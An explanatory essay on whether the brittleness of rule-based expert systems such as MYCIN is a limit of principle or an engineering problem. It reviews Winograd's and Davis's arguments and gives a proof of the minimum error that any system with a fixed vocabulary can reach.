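# Is the brittleness of knowledge-based systems a limit of principle or an engineering problem?

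## What is a knowledge-based system, and when does a case fall outside its categories?

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that draws conclusions from facts and rules that people have written down explicitly. The best-known kind is the expert system, which is designed to match a specialist at a narrow task such as choosing a drug or configuring a computer. An ordinary payroll program also contains much knowledge about taxes, as Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik noted in *Expert Systems* (1986), but its programmers have built that knowledge into the steps for computing pay and would have to recode the program before it could give tax advice. A knowledge-based payroll system would hold the tax rules separately, so it could also apply them to a hypothetical question, such as how two more deductions would change the tax due.

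Researchers call knowledge-based systems brittle because their performance drops sharply on cases just outside those their builders provided for. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford University, held that brittleness follows from the nature of rule-based systems. Others blamed too little knowledge, weak logic or poor maintenance, which more work might fix. Which view is right matters to any office that lets written rules decide cases without human review.

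### How MYCIN reaches a conclusion

A Stanford group developed MYCIN in the 1970s to help physicians choose antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that laboratories usually need 24 to 48 hours or more to identify a bacterium. A very sick patient cannot wait that long, so the physician has to make that choice on partial evidence.

The program has two main parts: a knowledge base, which stores the facts and rules of medicine, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case. The knowledge base held 200 rules at first and almost 500 by 1978. One rule, which van Melle reproduced in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, covers an organism that is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen. The program uses this rule to conclude, with a strength of 0.6 on a scale from -1 to 1, that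 the organism is of the genus *Bacteroides*.

Rules can mention only what the system has terms for, and this fixed set of terms is its vocabulary. In 1975 MYCIN had 65 "clinical parameters", such as the site of a culture or the patient's allergies. Each described a patient, a culture, an organism, a drug or an operation. The builders specified which answers each parameter would accept, which could be yes or no, a number, an item from a list or, in some cases, anything. Shortliffe wrote in *Details of the Consultation System* that a full set of values would describe a patient completely only if the parameters covered everything clinically relevant, and he called that "a dubious assumption at present".

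Somebody also has to describe the patient as values of those parameters. In MYCIN, the physician did most of this encoding by answering 50 or 60 questions. If the program had accepted free description, it would have had to recognise "an inflammation of the meninges, probably infectious" as meningitis. Shortliffe avoided this difficulty by having MYCIN print a yes-or-no question about whether there was evidence that the patient had meningitis. The physician therefore decides whether the patient's condition counts as meningitis, and can convey any doubt to the program only as a number beside the answer.

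The inference engine starts from a goal and works back to the evidence, a procedure known as backward chaining. Shortliffe traced the opening of a consultation:

1. The top rule, RULE092, leads to a choice of therapy if some organism requires it. The engine must therefore establish whether one does.
2. RULE090 concludes that an organism requires therapy if it is associated with significant disease. The engine now needs to establish significance.
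3. RULE038 concludes that an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile site. The engine needs the site of the culture.
4. No rule infers the site, so the program asks the physician.

Suppose the answer is "blood". Blood is on the list of normally sterile sites, so RULE038 succeeds and the organism counts as probably significant. RULE090 also requires that the infection and the organism's identity be known, and the search for the identity brings in rules such as the one about *Bacteroides*. Suppose the physician is certain of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the rod shape (0.8) and less sure about growth without oxygen (0.6). The engine takes the lowest of these numbers, 0.6, as the strength of the whole premise and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.6. This gives *Bacteroides* support of 0.36, which other rules may raise or lower. If any of the three conditions had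 been at 0.2 or below, the engine would have dropped the rule. Once the organism's identity is settled in this way, RULE090 can mark it for treatment, and the consultation moves on to the choice of drugs.

MYCIN's engine contains no medical knowledge, and the Stanford group later ran it with rules from electronics and tax advising. MYCIN could use only the information about a patient that its vocabulary and rules covered. Within its field, this was enough for outside specialists to rate its advice as highly as that of Stanford's own experts.

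### The cholera patient

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, tried MYCIN on a case outside that field. In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (1984), he called expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. For a patient with the cholera bacterium in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then. Cholera damages the intestines (as McCarthy explains in *Common Sense Knowledge*, part of the same lecture), and the resulting loss of fluid can kill while the antibiotic is still working.

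MYCIN has terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but none for illness or death. It makes no prognosis, so a physician cannot use it to find out what will happen if the patient receives penicillin. It also cannot represent two processes that happen at the same time, such as the bacteria dying while the body loses water. McCarthy thought that finding a convenient way to express common-sense knowledge about concurrent events was a major unsolved problem for the whole field. Bobrow and his co-authors described the same gap from the builder's perspective when they classed MYCIN as a "shallow" system, with no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure the diseases.

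The physicians who supplied the rules did have such knowledge, but they mostly passed on its results. William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, recalled in a 1993 retrospective that he had been puzzled by a rule against giving tetracycline to children under seven. He understood every word but could not see why the rule was correct. It is correct because the drug can permanently stain developing teeth. A physician who knows this can see when to set the rule aside, for instance when a child's life is in danger and no other drug will work. A program that stores only the prohibition has no basis for making that exception.

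McCarthy did not read the cholera case as a plain defeat for MYCIN, and it would be unfair to do so. He thought a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea, and in the closing discussion of *Common Sense Reasoning* he left open whether MYCIN itself needed common sense. A builder could also attach a remark about replacing fluids to the cholera entry, much as MYCIN already printed a note to modify a dose in renal failure. The remark might save this patient, but it would not help with the next disease that kills in a way MYCIN's vocabulary leaves out. Someone would have to think of that disease beforehand and add a remark for it too.

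### What goes wrong, and what the user sees

The simplest failure is a missing rule, where the vocabulary can describe the case but no rule treats it correctly. ONCOCIN, a later Stanford system that advised on cancer treatment, had such gaps. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described a program that searched ONCOCIN's knowledge base for them. The dose of one drug depended on three conditions with two relevant values each, so there were eight combinations. The program found that two had no rule giving a dose. In one of these, the patient was in the first cycle of chemotherapy, had blood counts that warranted a lower dose, and was not in the first cycle after significant radiation. ONCOCIN already had terms for all three conditions, so a specialist could fill the gap by supplying the dose.

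A missing term is a different problem, because the system cannot express the relevant fact. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and the program had no name for the bacterium. Adding a name is fairly easy, though someone must also enter the organism's properties and its sensitivity to each drug. Other omissions are harder to fix. MYCIN's variables do not range over patients, so the program never compares two people's infections, and adding organisms to its list would not change that.

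Sometimes the term exists but its meaning shifts between situations. MYCIN had a yes-no parameter for whether the patient was febrile, and three rules used it. A temperature of 38 degrees may be a warning sign in a frail eighty-year-old but matter little the day after an operation. If a physician answers "yes" for both patients, the rules receive the same input. The builders could add conditions for age and recent surgery, treating the shift in meaning as a set of missing terms and rules that they can supply one by one. Much of the dispute about brittleness is over whether such a list of qualifications ever ends.

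The MYCIN group knew that some of these repairs are harder than others. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the group's book on the project, lists incomplete rules and an incomplete set of concepts as separate sources of error. The group saw "no hope at present" of smoothly correcting an inappropriate conceptual scheme. They wrote that builders are always tempted to add more parameters and rules before rethinking the scheme, and so are slow to discover fundamental limitations.

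When a case falls outside a system's categories, for whatever reason, the user may get no answer, a request for help or a confident wrong answer. When the physician types "unknown", MYCIN ignores every rule that needs the missing fact, and it gives no answer on a point if no other rule can settle it. It asks for help when it cannot match a reply to its vocabulary, even after trying synonyms and spelling corrections. It then reports that it does not recognise the response, lists some acceptable ones and repeats the question. McCarthy found it "very stubborn" in this way about new bacteria. This stubbornness is useful because it alerts the physician that something does not fit, but the protection is lost if the physician picks the nearest name on the list to get past the question.

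The cholera recommendation is a confident wrong answer. MYCIN gave another when McCarthy, maliciously as the group put it, entered amniotic fluid as the site of a culture from a male patient. The program accepted the entry even though its knowledge base included a rule that male patients are not pregnant. Each word was in the vocabulary, so nothing triggered a request for help. A missing rule can also lead to a confident wrong answer if the builders have included a fallback that fires whenever no specific rule does, because the fallback supplies an answer and so hides the gap.

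### What "fails in principle" can mean

People who call brittleness a limit of principle may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

1. No finite rule set is sure to cover an open domain, meaning a field of use in which nobody can list beforehand all the facts that may matter. Chess, where the board and the rules settle what can matter, is not open in this sense.
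2. No fixed vocabulary can express every difference that matters.
3. No explicit representation, even one that people continually extend, can match human flexibility.

Claim 1 is only that there is no guarantee, and MYCIN's builders conceded this for their own field. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls it impossible to guarantee that the rules are correct and complete where knowledge is as "soft" as in medicine. Suwa and colleagues could detect missing rules by logic only where they could list every circumstance that called for a decision. Eight combinations fit in a small table, but if all 65 of MYCIN's parameters had just two values each, there would be about 37 billion billion combinations, many of them medically meaningless. Even a table of all these combinations would contain only cases that the system's vocabulary can describe.

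Claim 2 starts from that last point. The Stanford group advised choosing problems that fit a "closed world", where a reasonably small vocabulary covers the problem. This is sound advice for picking projects, but it avoids Claim 2 without refuting it. Even if Claim 2 is true, builders can keep adding terms as a remedy.

If claim 3 is true, that remedy cannot fully solve the problem. This claim is the closest to Winograd's position, but one can accept McCarthy's criticism of MYCIN without accepting it. McCarthy doubted that rules of MYCIN's type could adequately represent common-sense facts, and he described the methods of his day for changing programs as "education by brain surgery". But he expected better formal languages to help, including ones in which people could add exceptions without altering the existing statements. Claim 3 also uses human flexibility as its standard, which is a high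 one, and a system may fall well short of it and still do useful work.

The engineering claim, in contrast to all three, is that a reasonable amount of work can make failures rare, noticeable and repairable. It is compatible with Claims 1 and 2, because a system without any guarantee may still fail rarely and visibly. It can also be compatible with Claim 3 where the task requires less than human flexibility. The main disagreement is over whether failures in open domains can be caught in time and repaired faster than new ones appear.

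R1, later called XCON, is a good early case for treating brittleness as an engineering problem. The Digital Equipment Corporation used it to work out which parts a customer's computer needed and how they fitted together. As Bobrow and colleagues tell it, the prototype kept making mistakes and the company almost cancelled the project three times. A group then sorted the reported problems into types, such as wrong data about a part or incomplete knowledge of configuration, and made a particular person responsible for fixing each type. More than 50 person-years of work took the system from about 750 rules to about 3,500, and by 1986 it was configuring over 97 percent of the orders for one line of machines. Maintenance remained expensive, but the company found it well worth the money. Digital had an advantage over a hospital because it decided which parts existed and could describe them in a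 database. R1's record therefore supports the engineering view for nearly closed domains but doesn't show whether it holds for open ones.

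## Why did Winograd call brittleness a consequence of rules, and how did Davis answer?

Winograd was an artificial intelligence researcher who, around 1970, wrote SHRDLU, a program that carried out English instructions about toy blocks on a simulated table. He was among the first to see that its methods would not extend to everyday life. He gave his reasons in *Thinking Machines: Can There Be? Are We?*, a talk from April 1987 that appeared in a book in 1991 and again in *Mind <> Computer*, a 1995 special issue of the Slovenian computing journal *Informatica*.

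Winograd criticized a way of building programs that he called "patchwork rationalism". Descartes and Leibniz had wanted reasoning to proceed from certain truths. The builders of expert systems gave up on certainty and collected large numbers of partial rules, each of which holds only in some situations. They judge a program by whether its answers are good enough often enough. One textbook gives the rule that a spilled material is sulphuric acid if a test for sulphate ions is positive. Other substances also contain sulphate, so the builder has to add rules to catch the exceptions. Winograd saw no good reason to expect such patches to join up without gaps.

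### The argument in six statements

Winograd did not number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

1. The rules of a rule-based system relate the terms of its vocabulary to one another. They do not deal with how those terms apply to the world.
2. Builders write rules for the circumstances they think of, and in any realistically complex field they miss some that matter.
3. When a missed circumstance arises, the system applies its rules anyway, although nobody has checked that they make sense together in that case.
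4. Rules combine reliably only if each term has one fixed meaning, but the meaning of people's words depends on the situation.
5. Builders can add finer terms, or rules for reading the old terms, but somebody has to interpret these additions as well.
6. Builders therefore succeed only where they can narrow the field until gaps and shifts of meaning stop mattering, and most professional work does not allow this.

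Winograd concluded that brittleness is "a direct consequence of the nature of rule-based systems", and not just "insufficient engineering". He called the missed circumstances "gaps of anticipation", the trouble with meaning "the blindness of representation", and the narrowing "restriction of the domain".

### Gaps of anticipation

The designers of a system that advises on acid spills may not think of rain leaking into the building, a power failure, or a mislabeled bottle. A human expert who meets one of these falls back on common sense, but the program has only its rules. Its designers have to hope that two rules written for different circumstances will together handle a third. Winograd granted "a grain of truth" in the claim that combining rules in this way makes expert systems more flexible than conventional programs. But when the combination goes wrong, the designers may be unable to explain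 or repair the failure.

Repair is difficult because a wrong answer may come from a chance combination of rules that are all useful elsewhere, and changing one of them may break cases that used to work. Sometimes the builders cannot identify a definite mistake, as when a chess program keeps failing to find good moves. R1's engineers did manage such repairs, but they could check an answer against a parts database.

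Winograd's main example of builders trying to fill the gaps is CADUCEUS, a program for medical diagnosis. It had 500 disease profiles, 350 variations on them, several thousand symptoms and 6,500 rules. After fifteen years of work it was still not on the market, and by one report it gave the right diagnosis in only 75 percent of carefully selected test cases. Its medical expert, Jack Myers, believed that adding another 50 diseases would make it practical. The slow progress is some evidence against Myers's optimism, but it does not show that nobody could finish the program. The 75 percent figure is hard to judge without knowing how physicians scored on the same cases.

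The acid spill and Winograd's nuclear example both support Claim 1, that no finite set of rules is sure to cover an open domain. Winograd wrote that a plant may no longer fail because an operator falls asleep, but it may fail because no one thought of a rule for a particular fault that occurs while the emergency system is being tested and the backup is out of order. He argued that no amount of refinement can "guarantee the absence of such breakdowns".

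Elsewhere in the essay he made a much stronger claim. Organisations were then starting to build expert systems for air traffic control, nuclear plants and weapons, and he wrote that such programs were "almost certain to fail" in the cases where success matters most. The lack of a guarantee means only that the chance of failure is above zero, so this prediction does not follow from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one emergency in a hundred falls outside what the builders foresaw and that the system mishandles half of those. It then fails in one emergency out of 200, which is far from near-certain failure, even though nobody can promise to bring the rate down to zero.

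To complete his argument, Winograd would need to show that critical cases consist largely of combinations that builders miss. He may be partly right, because serious accidents often involve several faults at once, as in his example, and builders have few past cases of each combination to learn from. But builders also know which emergencies they fear and can put most of their effort into those. Accident records could show which effect is larger, but Winograd's discussion of gaps cites none.

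### "Is the patient eating?"

The second part of the argument would apply even if the builders had foreseen every circumstance. Winograd imagined a doctor asking a nurse, "Is the patient eating?" If the doctor is about to examine the patient, he is asking whether she is eating at this moment. If she is in hospital for anorexia, he is asking whether she has eaten some minimal amount in the past day. After surgery, he may be asking whether she has taken any nutrition by mouth. The nurse usually answers the right question without consciously choosing among these meanings.

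A medical system might contain one rule that applies only if Eating(x) holds of patient x, and other rules that conclude Eating(x) from other facts. If one rule writer meant "at this moment" and another meant "in the past day", the engine will still chain their rules together, because the symbols match. The conclusion may be wrong even though each rule is sensible. This can also happen when the person entering the case understands the term differently from the person who wrote the rule.

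One repair is to replace "Eating" with narrower terms, such as "Currently-Dining" and "Taking-Solids". Another is to add a rule that "Eating" means "Currently-Dining" in a context of immediate action. Someone must then decide what counts as such a context. An examination in five minutes presumably does, but an anaesthetic in two hours is less clear. The builder could set a limit of thirty minutes, but would then have to decide whether to measure to the start of the procedure or to the first sedative. "Currently-Dining" also needs interpretation, since a patient may have put down her fork but kept the tray. Each rule that fixes a term's meaning uses words whose own meaning the system does not represent, a problem Winograd called the "infinite regress of trying to decontextualize context".

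The regress is good evidence for Claim 2, that no fixed vocabulary can express every difference that matters. Whether it supports Claim 3, that even a continually extended representation must fall short of human flexibility, depends on how much ambiguity each repair leaves behind. If every round of repairs removed nine-tenths of the remaining misreadings, three rounds would leave one in a thousand of the original misreadings. The regress would never end, but a hospital might reasonably ignore it. If each new term introduced about as many misreadings as it removed, further rounds would achieve nothing. Winograd's example shows that there is always another question to ask, but not which of these patterns a real vocabulary follows.

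In practice, builders often stop the regress by leaving the interpretation to a person, as MYCIN's builders did with "meningitis". This works as long as the physician understands the question as the rule's author meant it. Part of the system's apparent competence is therefore the physician's, and an office that removes such a person to save money also loses their interpretation.

McCarthy took Winograd's examples seriously but did not accept his conclusion. Winograd had made a similar case in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), written with Fernando Flores. In one of the book's examples, a person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another answers yes, in the cells of the eggplant. In a short note, *Winograd's vagueness* (1986), McCarthy said he especially liked this example, and he admitted that some of the book's examples were problems for the formal methods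 AI had used so far. He expected to handle them with non-monotonic reasoning, in which a program can withdraw a conclusion when it learns more, and perhaps with a formal theory of contexts, which would let rules refer to the context in which a statement holds. Such a theory would make the repairs more systematic, but someone would still have to determine which context a real conversation belongs to.

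### Narrowing the domain

If gaps and shifting meanings cause brittleness, builders can avoid it by choosing tasks where neither arises. Winograd thought this explained why the most successful programs worked on board games and technical analysis. He quoted a remark by the computer scientist Anatol Holt about a brilliant chess move made while the house is burning down. The move is brilliant by the rules of chess, but those rules don't cover the fire. A doctor, lawyer or engineer has to know what makes sense in the situation as a whole.

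Winograd worried that builders who cannot find a narrow task will create one by leaving out parts of a broader one. The program may then give correct answers to irrelevant problems. For example, a medical system that evaluates physicians scores only the aspects of care it represents, so doctors whose pay or promotion depends on the score will gradually change how they practise. This can happen even if no single output is wrong. He also compared such programs with bureaucracies, which have the same strengths and the same rigidity.

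This part of Winograd's argument is a generalisation about where expert systems had worked by the late 1980s. It does not establish any of the three claims by itself, but if most valuable work lies in open domains, as he says, the first two matter in practice. R1 fits the generalisation well. MYCIN fits less well, because it gave good advice in medicine, which is on Winograd's list of unsuitable professions. He could fairly reply that choosing antibiotics for two kinds of infection is a restricted domain. But unless someone can say beforehand how narrow a domain must be to count as restricted, a critic can explain away every success this way.

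### Davis's reply

Randall Davis, an MIT computer scientist who had worked on the MYCIN project as a student, answered the general argument before Winograd gave the talk. In 1985 Winograd chaired a panel on the limits of expert systems at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Los Angeles. The other speakers were Davis, Stuart Dreyfus and Brian Smith. The panel's position papers appeared as *Expert Systems: How Far Can They Go?* (1985). AI Magazine printed a transcript in two parts in 1989, and its catalogue entry for the first part mistakenly dates the panel to that year.

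Davis defended rule-based systems but conceded that most are "guaranteed to fail occasionally". He thought critics should ask the same questions about human experts, who also fail occasionally, and he regarded the technology's weakness as temporary. He therefore accepted something like Claim 1 but denied that it settled the matter.

Davis gave clearer reasons for calling the weakness temporary in *Robustness and Transparency in Intelligent Systems*, a longer piece about automation on a future space station. He called the expert systems of the day "idiots savant" and blamed their brittleness on the kind of knowledge in their rules. A typical rule might record that a college student with fatigue, fever and a sore throat probably has mononucleosis. Like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, it records an association that experts have seen but not the reason for it, so the program cannot judge a patient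 who almost fits. On this view, brittleness comes from storing associations without the theory behind them, and builders can fix it by supplying the theory.

Davis illustrated what he wanted with the second space shuttle mission. The shuttle had three fuel cells, which combined hydrogen and oxygen to make electricity and produced drinking water as a by-product. Meters checked the water for contamination by potassium hydroxide, a chemical in the cells. Before launch the meters read high, which controllers dismissed as a familiar but unexplained oddity. When gas-flow readings also went high, they blamed the sensors. About three hours into the sequence, one cell began to carry less of the load, which suggested that water was flooding it. Controllers considered flushing the cell out but realised that escaping potassium hydroxide might solidify and block a line that all three cells shared. They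 eventually shut the cell down. About an hour later, engineers recognised that pressure in the shut-down cell could fall faster on one side than on the other, and that gas might then cross over and explode. Nobody had foreseen this danger. They restarted the cell with its supply valves closed so that it would use up the remaining gas.

Analysis after the mission found that a small particle had blocked a nozzle in the water separator and that the meter had been right. No rule in a manual covered this fault. The engineers dealt with it because they knew how the parts connected, what each one did and some basic chemistry. Davis proposed to give programs a model with the same sort of knowledge. He wanted it to supplement rules, not replace them, and he admitted that building it was "no small undertaking".

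Davis also saw that models do not remove the original difficulty. Every model is a simplification, so none is complete, and a model that left nothing out would be too large to use. Astronauts sent to repair the Solar Max satellite failed at their first attempt to attach to it because someone had added hardware near the attachment point without documenting it. An engineer also has to know which model to use. In the fuel-cell case the reasoning moved from physics to chemistry to electronics as needed, and Davis listed automating such choices as an open research problem. His word "temporary" was therefore a forecast about research that others had yet to do.

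*An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems* finds insufficient evidence that the first expert systems behaved badly because their methods were shallow. It finds evidence only that they lacked knowledge in general, and adds that they already used most of the supposedly deep methods. This counts against Winograd, who blamed the rules themselves, and weakens Davis's contrast between associations and models. Winograd could still accept that the programs lacked knowledge and ask whether anyone could write the missing knowledge down.

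Davis and Winograd also had different material in mind. Davis wrote about physical devices and largely set aside models of human behaviour and social systems. A pump's designer chooses its function, and the designers of a space station can make it easier to model, as Davis recommended. Winograd's examples depend on words such as "eating" and "negligent", which get their meaning from what people are trying to do. A system builder could accept Davis's approach for fuel cells and still doubt that it would help a program decide whether someone had been negligent.

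### Does the argument apply to people too?

Davis's question about human experts weakens Claim 1 the most. Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits (1993) later gave the general reason in *What is a Knowledge Representation?*. A person or program planning to assemble a bicycle has to reason with an internal stand-in for the wheels and chain. The only fully accurate representation of a thing is the thing itself, so every stand-in leaves something out. They concluded that any reasoner that considers the natural world for long enough and broadly enough is "guaranteed to err", whatever its method. They allowed that a well-chosen representation might eliminate error on a specific task, much as a road map can omit every tree and still be right about the roads. But in open domains, physicians have no more guarantee against error than MYCIN does, so the lack of one cannot be a problem specific to rules.

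They also gave a more favorable account of what Winograd called blindness. The world contains far too much detail for any reasoner to consider, and a representation helps by picking out what deserves attention. They compared it to strong glasses that bring one part into focus and blur the rest. MYCIN's builders saw diagnosis in terms of links between symptoms and diseases, while the builders of INTERNIST, the forerunner of CADUCEUS, saw it as matching a patient against typical diseases. Either choice hides something, but people make such choices too, and a specialist's training can cause the specialist to miss things.

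The regress of interpretation is a separate argument. If the nurse understood "eating" by consulting an inner rule, she would need another rule to interpret that one, and so on, and would never answer the doctor. She does answer, so at some point she must respond without consulting a rule. A program also stops somewhere, when it checks whether the symbol Eating(x) is in its store. The regress therefore shows that neither people nor programs can base all their understanding on explicit rules of interpretation. To show that programs are worse off than people, Winograd also needs the premise that a person's response draws on a background of experience that nobody can turn into facts and rules. He cited Heidegger and other phenomenologists for this premise but did not insist on it. He called the builder's task "extremely difficult, if not theoretically impossible", which leaves open whether it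 is impossible in principle, a question his remark about the nature of rule-based systems had seemed to settle.

Winograd responds to the comparison with human experts by arguing that a person can step back and reframe the problem. Experts make mistakes, but an expert who notices that a case makes no sense in the usual terms can look for other terms, while a rule-based system keeps using the terms it has. If he is right, counting errors misses the important difference, because two advisers with the same error rate may act very differently when the problem turns out to have been framed wrongly.

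The shuttle case offers some support to both men. The controllers first explained away a correct reading because it did not fit what they expected, which is the kind of blindness Winograd attributed to programs. Later the engineers stopped asking how to revive a failing cell and began asking whether a dead one might explode. People can reframe a problem, but they may do it late and under pressure. Davis gave reasons not to count on them to do it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, so many alarms went off that operators could hardly tell them apart, and on another shuttle flight a single alarm sounded more than 250,000 times in three days.

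Davis thought a program could help people reframe a problem before it could do so alone. He argued that a person who overrides a program is judging that its model does not suit the situation, so builders should make the model and its assumptions visible for that person to judge. The reframing is still left to a person, who must be present and have time to think. Digital could correct R1 after a bad order and lose only some money, whereas the shuttle's engineers had to find the new description of their problem while the cell was still dangerous.

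## What can be proved about a system with a fixed vocabulary?

A short proof settles one part of the dispute between Winograd and Davis. If situations that need different treatment have the same description in a system's vocabulary, the system must get some of them wrong, however good its rules are. The proof uses no premise about meaning or human understanding, so both men could accept it. They could still disagree about how often such situations arise and how easily builders can add terms to distinguish them.

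### Two situations, one description

Write φ for the encoding, so that φ(s) is the description of situation s in the system's vocabulary. The rules assign an action r(d) to every description d. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose situations s and t have the same description, so φ(s) = φ(t).
2. The rules work only from the description, so r(φ(s)) = r(φ(t)), and the system takes the same action in both.
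3. If no single action is right in both, the system acts wrongly in at least one.

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) gives an example of such a pair. Some traffic lights respond to metal detectors under the road, and a bicycle may contain too little iron to trigger them. A waiting cyclist and an empty road then produce the same signal. No program that works from this signal alone can turn the light green for the cyclist without also turning it green when the road is empty.

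The same reasoning gives the lowest error rate that any set of rules can reach. Take all the cases that share a description d, and let P(a is right | d) be the proportion of them in which action a is right. The rules have to choose one action for the whole group, and they do best with the action that is right most often. They then get a proportion 1 − max over a of P(a is right | d) wrong. Averaging over all descriptions, weighted by how often each occurs, gives:

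lowest error rate = E[1 − max over a of P(a is right | φ)]

Here E stands for the average. Choosing among actions at random does not help, because a mixture of actions is right no more often than the best action in it.

Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, use the same formula and note that re-encoding the data can raise the minimum but never lower it. For example, a program can separate positive numbers from negative ones perfectly, but not if each number is first replaced with its absolute value, because 3 and −3 then look the same. A new term therefore cannot lower the minimum if the program computes it from the old description. To lower it, the term has to add information about the situation, from another question or sensor.

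### An invented example

Winograd's acid spill, with rain leaking into the building, illustrates the formula. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a system describes 1,000 spills as "acid, indoors". In 970 of them, the right action is to neutralise the acid. In the other 30, water is leaking in and the right action is to evacuate. A rule that always neutralises makes 30 errors, and a rule that always evacuates makes 970. Every rule set that uses this vocabulary therefore errs on at least 30 spills, or 3 percent.

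Suppose the builders add the term "water on the floor", and staff report it in 24 of the 30 dangerous spills and in no other spill. The system can then evacuate for those 24. The remaining 976 spills still share one description, and 6 of them need evacuation, so the minimum falls to 6 errors, or 0.6 percent.

Counting errors gives the same weight to a needless evacuation as to a missed one. If a missed evacuation does 100 times as much harm, always neutralising causes 3,000 units of harm and always evacuating causes 970, so the best rule under the old vocabulary is always to evacuate. With the new term, the best rule is to evacuate only for the 24 reported leaks and neutralise the rest, which lowers the harm to 600 units and avoids evacuating for ordinary spills.

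The proof still holds if the system can refer difficult cases to a person. Referral is one more action, and under the old vocabulary the system cannot distinguish the 30 dangerous spills from the others. It can only refer all 1,000, none, or a random selection.

### How large is the minimum?

In chess the minimum can be zero, because the rules of the game settle which facts matter and a program can record all of them. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) lists the facts besides the arrangement of the pieces that can change the legal result: castling rights, the possibility of an en passant capture, the count towards a draw under the fifty-move rule, and the history of repeated positions. The same project tried to save computation by merging positions that a game can reach by different routes. Once the program kept every relevant difference, most of the apparent matches disappeared.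 Merging avoided less than 0.2 percent of the neural network's evaluations and made the search about 8 percent slower. A vocabulary that loses nothing can therefore take more computation to use, which is one reason builders choose coarser ones.

Some recent chess programs have a vocabulary that cannot express the earlier positions in a game. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network that chooses moves from the current position alone. A game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, and the network cannot detect when this is about to happen. Its builders added a check that marks a move as a draw if it would immediately trigger the rule, but the program still cannot plan ahead to avoid being forced into such a draw. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) reports the same problem in another program, which reached a winning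 position against the strong engine Stockfish and then allowed a draw by repetition.

Both programs learned to play from examples, but the proof applies to them as much as to MYCIN because it holds whether a person wrote r or a training process produced it. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) uses this limit to protect data from people who want to train a model on it, by altering the data to raise the minimum error.

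A vocabulary can leave out a lot without raising the minimum error rate. If the day of the week never affects how to treat a spill, a description without it loses information but causes no errors. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) shows that, with two possible answers, an encoding is harmless in this sense exactly when it never merges a case where the evidence favours one answer with a case where it favours the other.

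But an encoding that is harmless in one place may be harmful in another. Rimanic and colleagues give an example in which recording only whether a point lies inside a circle separates two classes perfectly in one set of data and mixes them in a second. They also prove that the added error stays small if the two populations are similar enough. In the invented example, a chemical plant beside a river might have 200 leaks in 1,000 spills. The original vocabulary would then have a minimum error of 20 percent there, so builders cannot assume that the error they measured at one site will hold at the next.

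*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tested a fixed vocabulary that hospitals use, the nine facts in the Glasgow-Blatchford score. The score helps emergency doctors decide whether to admit a patient with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The facts include blood pressure, pulse and sex, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, and a doctor can find out about them by asking.

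The researchers had records of 3,617 patients and paired patients who were identical on all nine facts. Any rule that uses only those facts has to treat both members of a pair alike. In 44 of 1,000 such pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two later needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or returned to hospital after discharge. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of the 44, whereas guessing would have been right in about 22. The doctors were therefore using information that the nine facts leave out, and no program restricted to those facts could fully reproduce it.

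The doctors nevertheless did no better than the score overall. They admitted 86 percent of patients, although only about 42 percent turned out to need it, and 55 percent of their decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time and would have caught 98 percent of the patients who needed care, against the doctors' 99 percent. The vocabulary lacked relevant information that the doctors had, but a simple rule used what it contained more consistently than the doctors used their fuller information. The study did not account for the possibility that admission itself changed what happened to a patient.

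A hospital can use both algorithms and human judgment. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) developed a method that finds groups of cases that predictive algorithms cannot distinguish, and uses human judgment only in the groups where it improves the predictions. They found that algorithms often beat people on average, but that people still improved the predictions in particular groups, which the method could identify in advance.

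A system's actual error rate may also be far above the minimum, since the formula assumes the best possible rule for every description. Adding a term never raises the minimum, but it multiplies the descriptions for which somebody must write rules or collect examples. Rimanic and colleagues found that with limited data a simpler encoding often gives better results, even if it discards some useful information.

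### What happens when the vocabulary can grow

The proof assumes that φ is fixed. If the builders add a question about leaking water, they change φ, and the minimum falls from 30 to 6. The proof applies again to each new vocabulary, with a minimum specific to that vocabulary. It does not limit what a system can achieve if it keeps gaining terms, so it does not support Claim 3, that even a continually extended representation must fall short of human flexibility.

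It also does not establish Claim 2, that no fixed vocabulary can express every difference that matters. That claim needs the further premise that in an open domain some pair of situations will always share a description and call for different actions. Winograd's examples make this premise plausible but do not prove it.

Like Davis's point about occasional failure, the proof applies to people as well as programs. A doctor who received only the nine facts could not tell the paired patients apart either. The emergency doctors had an advantage because they could decide what to ask the patient, while a program has only the inputs its builders gave it.

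### Checking the program and checking the model

Computer scientists can sometimes prove that a program is correct, but such a proof does not rule out errors of this sort. Smith, who was on the 1985 panel with Winograd and Davis, explained why in a talk that summer at a Budapest symposium on accidental nuclear war.

Smith pictured a model between the computer and the world, which is the designers' simplified version of that world. To prove a program correct, they write a specification of what it should achieve in terms of the model, then show that any system following the program will satisfy the specification. The proof checks the relation between computer and model, but not the relation between model and world, for which Smith said there was no theory at all.

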